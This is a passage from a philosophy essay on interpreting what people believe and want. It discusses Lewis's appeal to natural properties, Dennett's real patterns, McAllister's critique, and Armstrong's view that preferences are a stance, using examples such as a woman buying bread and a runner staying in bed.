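On both interpretations, the expected value of the loaves is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so she buys them just as eagerly. But the interpretations differ on how well her life is going. If the loaves of 2031 are ordinary bread, she gets what she wants on the first interpretation and what she least wants on the second.

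### Lewis's appeal to natural properties

Lewis concluded that an interpreter needs a further constraint, and that it has to concern what a person believes or wants instead of what happens inside her.

David Lewis held that every set of actual and possible objects has a matching property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains, so there is a property of being either bread before 2030 or a stone afterwards. But he thought that only some properties mark real divisions in the world. Physicists discover the perfectly natural ones, such as electric charge, and other properties are natural to a greater or lesser degree. On his view, the more natural the properties in a belief or desire, the more eligible it is for an interpreter to attribute. Other things equal, an interpreter should say that someone wants a long life, rather than that she wants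 a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks.

Lewis applied the same idea to a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. "Quaddition" gives the same answers as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 whenever either number is above some very high limit. If a student has never worked with numbers that large, nothing she has done shows that she means to add rather than quadd. Lewis answers that addition is the default interpretation because quaddition is less natural. The student could still intend to quadd, but she would have to say or think something that made the ordinary interpretation fit badly. Similarly, the woman could want stones from 2030, but only if she gave an interpreter some reason to think so.

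Lewis thought that the bias towards natural contents was part of what it is for a belief or desire to have a content at all. If so, the correct interpretation must favour natural contents, just as a winning chess position must follow the rules of chess. The bias isn't a discovery about human psychology, and Lewis didn't mean it as a bold guess for interpreters to make without evidence.

In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams (2011) traces the idea to Lewis's theory of laws of nature, in which the laws are the regularities in whichever true theory best combines simplicity with information. But anyone can make a theory look simple by inventing a word for "lives in a world where this theory is true", much as the runner's neighbour could invent the word "heavy" for the mornings she stayed in bed. Lewis therefore compared theories only when they were written in words for perfectly natural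 properties. He could then measure how natural any other property is by the length of its shortest definition in those words. Naturalness would thus spare an interpreter from having to choose the vocabulary in which description length is measured.

This measure gives odd results for everyday desires. A definition of bread in terms of charge and mass would be enormously long, and a definition of stones might well be shorter. Williams thinks Lewis's version has implausible commitments and considers several ways to replace it.

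### Natural desires and reasonable desires

An interpreter could use naturalness in two ways. He could count it as a separate advantage, alongside fit and charity, or he could count it only where it affects whether a belief or desire is reasonable. The difference shows up in cases like these:

| Desire | Natural, compared with wanting bread? | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| Bread for dinner | The same | Yes |
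| Stones for dinner | At least as natural | No |
| A salary until 2030 and a pension afterwards | Less natural | Yes |
| Bread until 2030 and stones afterwards | Less natural | No |

If naturalness counts separately from reasonableness, the interpreter has some reason not to attribute the third desire, even though it is ordinary in someone who plans to retire in 2030. Naturalness also gives him no reason to reject the second. If he considers only what is reasonable, he judges both cases correctly.

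Many philosophers, mostly in discussions of language, have read Lewis as treating naturalness as a separate factor. On this orthodox reading, a word means whichever property has the best combination of naturalness and fit with how people use the word. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, argues that this is only a useful rule of thumb, and that for Lewis naturalness mattered to meaning only because it mattered to rationality. On Weatherson's reading, an interpreter uses naturalness to judge which beliefs are reasonable, uses those judgements to work out what people think, and uses what they think to work out what their words mean.

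Weatherson also argues that there are two kinds of naturalness. One is metaphysical and helps determine what the laws of nature are. The other concerns which properties we can sensibly generalise about. Greenness is not very natural in the first sense, because it has no special place in physics. It is natural in the second, because after seeing many green emeralds we can reasonably conclude that the next will be green. Weatherson thinks interpretation depends on the second kind.

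The woman with the loaves shows why even an interpreter who asks only what is reasonable has to treat some properties as better than others. Everything that has nourished her on Saturdays was bread, but it was also "bread before 2030 or a stone afterwards". If she could generalise equally well from either description, her experience would give her as much reason to expect nourishment from stones in 2031 as from bread. Weatherson points out that someone who treated all properties alike could never learn anything about cases she hadn't observed.

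Weatherson allows that the difference might depend on how humans generalise rather than on the world, in which case human habits would exclude the twisted interpretation. The philosopher David Chalmers finds the general idea interesting, but sees little reason to believe that natural properties fix what we think largely independently of how our minds work.

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, thinks Lewis could have dropped naturalness without much damage. If someone orders mushroom soup, an interpreter might say that she wants a mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. That desire is unnatural, but the interpreter can reject it simply because people don't have desires like that. He would reject a desire for a saucer of mud for the same reason. Mud is no less natural than soup, so he needs a rule about what people desire anyway. Elliott agrees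 that naturalness was only one of several constraints, and calls it mostly a distraction.

The evidence about what Lewis thought favours this reading. Schwarz points out that Lewis had essentially finished his theories of language and thought before he adopted natural properties in about 1983, and didn't mention them when he summarised his view of language in 1986. The passages that support the orthodox reading come mainly from Lewis's reply to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that almost any interpretation can make a consistent theory true. Lewis said there that he was discussing the problem on Putnam's terms and would rather start with thought than with language. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride dispute this account. Schwarz replies in *Lewis on magnetism* that the orthodox theory gives no role to the social conventions on which Lewis based the meanings of words.

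The argument also affects whether the theory works. In 2007 Williams described an interpretation on which ordinary sentences are about a mathematical structure. The sentences people accept are true on this interpretation, and its subject matter is quite natural, so naturalness can't rule it out. Hawthorne's *Craziness and metasemantics* (2007) was one of two published commentaries on Williams's argument, and according to Weatherson neither challenged Williams's orthodox reading of Lewis.

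Weatherson replies that people's actions make no sense under the strange interpretation. When O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", Daniels walks to the fridge. If O'Leary had stated a theorem, Daniels would have no reason to get up. The philosopher Michael Morreau suggested that the walk might be a reply in some sign language. Weatherson answers with a case that involves more effort. When the mayor of New York announced that Lower Manhattan was being evacuated before a hurricane, Weatherson packed up and left with an infant. That would be an absurd amount of trouble to go to in response to a remark about mathematics.

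This reply works against Williams's example, but only because the interpreter is asking which actions make sense. The woman's disguised stones are harder to rule out this way, because buying them would make as much sense as buying bread. To reject them, the interpreter has to say that it would be unreasonable to expect or want stones to replace bread in 2030.

### Dennett's dots

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, approaches the problem from behaviour. He asks when a pattern in data is real, and answers using six frames of 900 dots each. A computer made every frame by printing ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black squares, and then adding random noise, more to some frames than to others. The squares are almost perfect in one frame, visible through the noise in others, and completely lost in the last.

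Someone who wants to send a frame to a friend can always list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the squares are fairly clear, it is shorter to describe them and then list the exceptions. Suppose the noise simply gives some of the dots the wrong colour. The number of bits needed to say how many exceptions there are and where they fall is then:

| Share of dots with the wrong colour | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions |
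|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 80 |
| 10% | 90 | 427 |
| 25% | 225 | 735 |
| 50% | 450 | 905 |

Describing the squares takes a few more bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong, a description that uses the squares is still shorter than the full list. With half of them wrong, mentioning the squares only makes the description longer. Dennett's rule is that a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Giving each frame a short name, such as F, doesn't count, because a system with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long.

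More than one pattern can pass this test. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, gives the 16-digit string 0110111001101110. Counting one bit for each digit of the pattern and one for each error, "repeat 01" takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits and "repeat 01101111" takes 8 + 2 = 10. Both descriptions are shorter than the string. Gładziejewski says that how far a description compresses the data is an objective matter, but that the best one to use also depends on someone's goals and how much effort they can spare.

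Dennett makes the same point with two gamblers who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a lot of noise. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones calls noise, so Brown makes fewer mistakes but does more work. If Jones is right 75 per cent of the time and Brown 95 per cent, then at even odds Jones gains an average of 50 cents for each dollar bet and Brown gains 90 cents. But if Brown takes twice as long over each bet, Jones makes a dollar in the time Brown makes 90 cents. Brown might call Jones's pattern an illusion, but Jones could reply that using it earns more money.

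Dennett moves from dots to minds using John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell is on if exactly three of its neighbours were on, unchanged if exactly two were, and off otherwise. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly with this rule. But in principle, a grid of about ten trillion cells could contain a computer programmed to play chess. An observer who realised this could predict the grid much more easily by asking what a good chess player would do next. The prediction would sometimes fail, because the program might play badly or stray cells might break the machine. Similarly, we can easily predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, though nobody could work it out from the light entering his eyes and the chemistry of his nerves.

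### Two equally good interpretations of Ella

Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants. Suppose each makes 1,000 predictions about her. They make the same prediction 900 times, and are right in 850 of those cases. In the other 100 cases they disagree, and each is right 50 times, so both are right 90 per cent of the time overall. If neither can find a pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use those mistakes to improve.

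Some of the disagreements may be trivial, such as whether Ella will order steak or lobster, but Dennett insists that others could be as serious as whether she will kill herself. If Brown predicts this correctly, Jones can count his own mistake as one of the errors he always expected, just as Brown did with the lobster. Dennett concludes that there could be two different and equally real patterns in Ella's behaviour, with no deeper fact about which describes her real beliefs. An interpreter can still be plainly wrong. He is no longer describing a pattern if he has to explain that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates because of a fantasy, and then has to explain the fantasy.

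This is hard to accept in the most serious case. If Ella had been planning her death for weeks, Jones missed something more important about her than lobster, even if the two errors count equally in his record. Dennett could reply that such plans would normally affect many other predictions, so Jones would seldom do as well as Brown overall. That is probably true, but it shows only that such a case would be rare, not that Jones's interpretation would be as good as Brown's when it occurred.

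Dennett calls this position mild realism and places four other philosophers around it:

- Jerry Fodor is the strongest realist. He holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, more clearly, as sentences in a language of thought written in the brain.
- Davidson also ties belief to patterns in behaviour, but compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales. Dennett thinks he overlooked cases like Ella's, where the interpreters make different predictions.
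- Richard Rorty holds that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett replies that astrologers see patterns too, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on them, only by selling them to others.
- Paul Churchland expects neuroscientists to find a much better pattern, after which people will give up talk of beliefs. Dennett answers that a description of every neuron might predict more but would be far too much work to use.

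The reply to Rorty seems right, since talk of beliefs and desires helps strangers predict each other and astrology doesn't. But successful prediction can't rule out the twisted interpretation, with the woman's disguised stones, because it predicts exactly the same purchases as the plain one. Dennett can prefer the plain interpretation because it is shorter, but that only makes it more convenient and doesn't show that she really wants bread.

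### Endless ways to divide the data

In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that Dennett has no good way to separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern you choose and a remainder. Suppose the woman buys 2, 2, 3 and 2 loaves in four weeks. An interpreter could see a pattern of 2, 2, 2, 2 with one extra loaf in the third week. He could equally choose the pattern 7, 0, 5, 1 and treat the remainder, −5, 2, −2, 1, as noise.

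Scientists find several patterns in the same data. Sea level, for example, is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates, about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies, and 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. Each pattern has its own cause and leaves a different amount of the variation unexplained.

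McAllister rejects both tests he finds in Dennett for whether a pattern is real. The first is whether the pattern continues in new data, but every pattern continues with some amount of noise, and any limit on how much to allow would be arbitrary. The second is whether the pattern shortens the description. McAllister objects that this depends on what else affects the data. Suppose the woman always buys one loaf for herself, and then starts shopping for neighbours whose orders vary wildly. Her own habit is as real as before, but it no longer shortens the record much. James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to tighten the second test by rejecting any pattern if a more economical one does the same job. McAllister replies that this would leave at most one real pattern in each set of data, and they give no reason to expect only one.

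He concludes that all patterns are equally real. He argues that since the world causes the data as a whole, some part of the world must cause each component. This step is doubtful. Something caused the woman to buy two loaves in the first week, but it doesn't follow that one thing caused her to buy seven and another caused her to buy minus five. Rotation and tides both act on the sea, and oceanographers can study them separately, but nobody could separately study a cause of the seven loaves and a cause of the minus five.

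McAllister's example of changing noise is more damaging. It shows that a habit can exist without being easy to see in a particular record, and the same is true of a desire. Dennett's test can show that attributing a desire helps an interpreter describe the observed behaviour, which is a weaker claim than that the person has the desire.

### Looking inside the head

Two mechanisms can also produce the same pattern. One program might sort a list of names by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and another by merging shorter lists. Both give the same output for every input, so the outputs cannot show which program is running. Dennett gives a similar example using a second set of frames. The computer scattered black dots most thickly around five evenly spaced positions. It then repeatedly placed a small window at random and gave all the dots inside it the majority's colour. This gradually produced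 sharp-looking bars, although no step drew a bar. Dennett thinks it can be sensible to ignore such differences in mechanism and use the simplest description of the result.

That is fine for someone who only wants to send the picture, but less satisfactory for interpreting the runner, who may dislike the rain or may be sleeping through her alarm. If a recording of her brain showed that she never woke up on wet mornings, the interpreter should stop saying that she chose to stay in bed because of the rain. Facts about her brain can therefore correct an interpretation that fits all of her outward behaviour.

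Facts about the woman's brain can't easily settle what she wants, though. Suppose Fodor is right and a scientist finds a sentence in her brain that causes her to buy bread. The scientist still has to translate it, and it might mean "get bread" or "get bread until 2030 and stones afterwards". Lewis made this point about the student doing sums. An interpreter can misread whatever is written in the student's brain as an instruction to quadd. Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example involves the same difficulty, because the variables in a brain have no labels.

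According to Elliott, Lewis thinks we assign contents to a person's states much as we assign numbers to temperatures, to keep track of what causes the states and what they cause. On this view, it doesn't matter what the brain represents. A person can want bread without having a brain state that contains a sentence about bread, just as a temperature can be assigned the number 30 without representing that number.

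The philosopher Adam Pautz treats conscious experience as more basic. On his view, the woman's experience of how a loaf looks and tastes doesn't depend on an interpreter assigning it to her, and it helps to fix what her other mental states are about. The interpreter can start from these experiences and ask what it would be reasonable for someone with them to believe and want. This would help with Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's objection that an interpreter can't judge whether someone's beliefs are reasonable without already knowing her evidence.

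Experience alone doesn't rule out the disguised stones, however, because they would taste exactly like bread. The interpreter still needs a standard of reasonable belief to reject them. He also needs some other way to find out what her experiences are like, since he can't infer them from her behaviour without interpreting it.

### Preferences as a stance

All of these views except Rorty's and Churchland's allow for facts about what people want. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, denies that there are any. He had proved with Mindermann that any goal fits any behaviour. A reader accepted that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a planner and reward function from the pair produced by negating both, but suggested that we might still use it to distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong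 replied that to say someone has certain preferences is to take a stance towards her for some purpose.

Armstrong contrasts this stance with Dennett's strategy of treating something as a rational agent. Dennett's strategy is meant to predict what the agent will do, while Armstrong's stance is meant to work out someone's preferences in order to satisfy them. The two feel like the same thing because humans evolved to understand each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, which usually gives both good predictions and plausible desires. But this method is simple only for beings who already have the ability. Similarly, "Thor is angry" seems a simpler explanation of thunder than electromagnetism, although a full account of an angry god would be far more complicated. An AI without our instincts could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong writes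 that it "would not be wrong."

This evolutionary explanation accounts well for why people readily agree about each other's mistakes, but it doesn't show that there is no fact for them to agree about. Humans also evolved to see solid objects easily, and that is no reason to doubt that tables exist. Armstrong's stronger evidence is the theorem, but it shows only that behaviour and simplicity don't determine preferences. Someone who believes in Lewis's constraints can accept the theorem and say that the constraints are part of what having a preference means.

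Such constraints may be no less arbitrary than a choice of stance. In an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Williams imagines a community who report every length as a plain number, saying that a table's length is 2 where we would say two metres. They can explain exactly what makes this true, but their explanation includes an arbitrary choice of measuring stick. Williams worries that naturalness could be a similarly arbitrary addition to a theory of what people think. Charity is easier to defend if, as Williams thinks, it serves the purpose for which we interpret people. When we can see someone as rational, we can offer her reasons and expect her to respond to them.

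On this account, some stances still serve a given purpose better than others. A stance that treats all behaviour as perfectly rational serves Williams's purpose badly, however well it predicts, because it gives us no way to tell someone that she has made a mistake.

### When the balance of charity and fit is wrong

The positions disagree about what, if anything, could make an interpreter wrong to excuse too many choices or too few:

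| Position | Can the balance be wrong? |
|---|---|
| Lewis | Yes. The correct balance is part of what belief and desire are, though it may be vague. |
| Fodor | Yes. The brain could contain different beliefs and desires from those on the most charitable and best-fitting interpretation. |
| Pautz | Yes, if it conflicts with the person's experiences or with what they make reasonable. |
| Davidson | Yes, if it makes the person less intelligible than another would. Some differences are only differences of scale. |
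| Dennett | Yes, if another balance gives clearly better or simpler predictions. If two do equally well, neither is wrong. |
| McAllister | No, if the argument about patterns extends to desires, because every division into pattern and noise is equally real. |
| Rorty | Only by the standards of people who share the practice. |
| Churchland | There is nothing to get right, because beliefs and desires don't exist. |
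| Armstrong | Not about the world, but it can be wrong for a purpose. |

Lewis's answer allows more vagueness than it may seem to. He thought it obvious that our words have a fairly definite meaning, and Schwarz adds that the belief in a perfectly definite meaning is only a prejudice. Lewis never ranked his constraints, so they might rule out the interpretation involving the woman's stones but leave open whether the runner wants to run in the rain. He and Dennett would then often give the same advice about the runner. They would differ mainly about the stones interpretation, which Lewis could call false and Dennett only clumsy.

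On Fodor's view, sentences in the brain settle what a person wants, so everyone could be wrong about what a friend wants even after a lifetime of successful predictions and conversations. Dennett thinks this claim goes far beyond the evidence. An interpreter can learn from the brain without accepting it, since a recording that shows the runner asleep at seven is useful on any of these views that allow her to have desires.

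Armstrong's answer makes the least difference to someone with a clear purpose. The friend outside the runner's door wants to do what is good for her, so he still has to ask whether ringing the bell would help her, and he can get it wrong. But he can't check his answer against a further fact about what she prefers. If another friend takes a stance on which she is better off in bed, the two will have to argue about what it means to help her.
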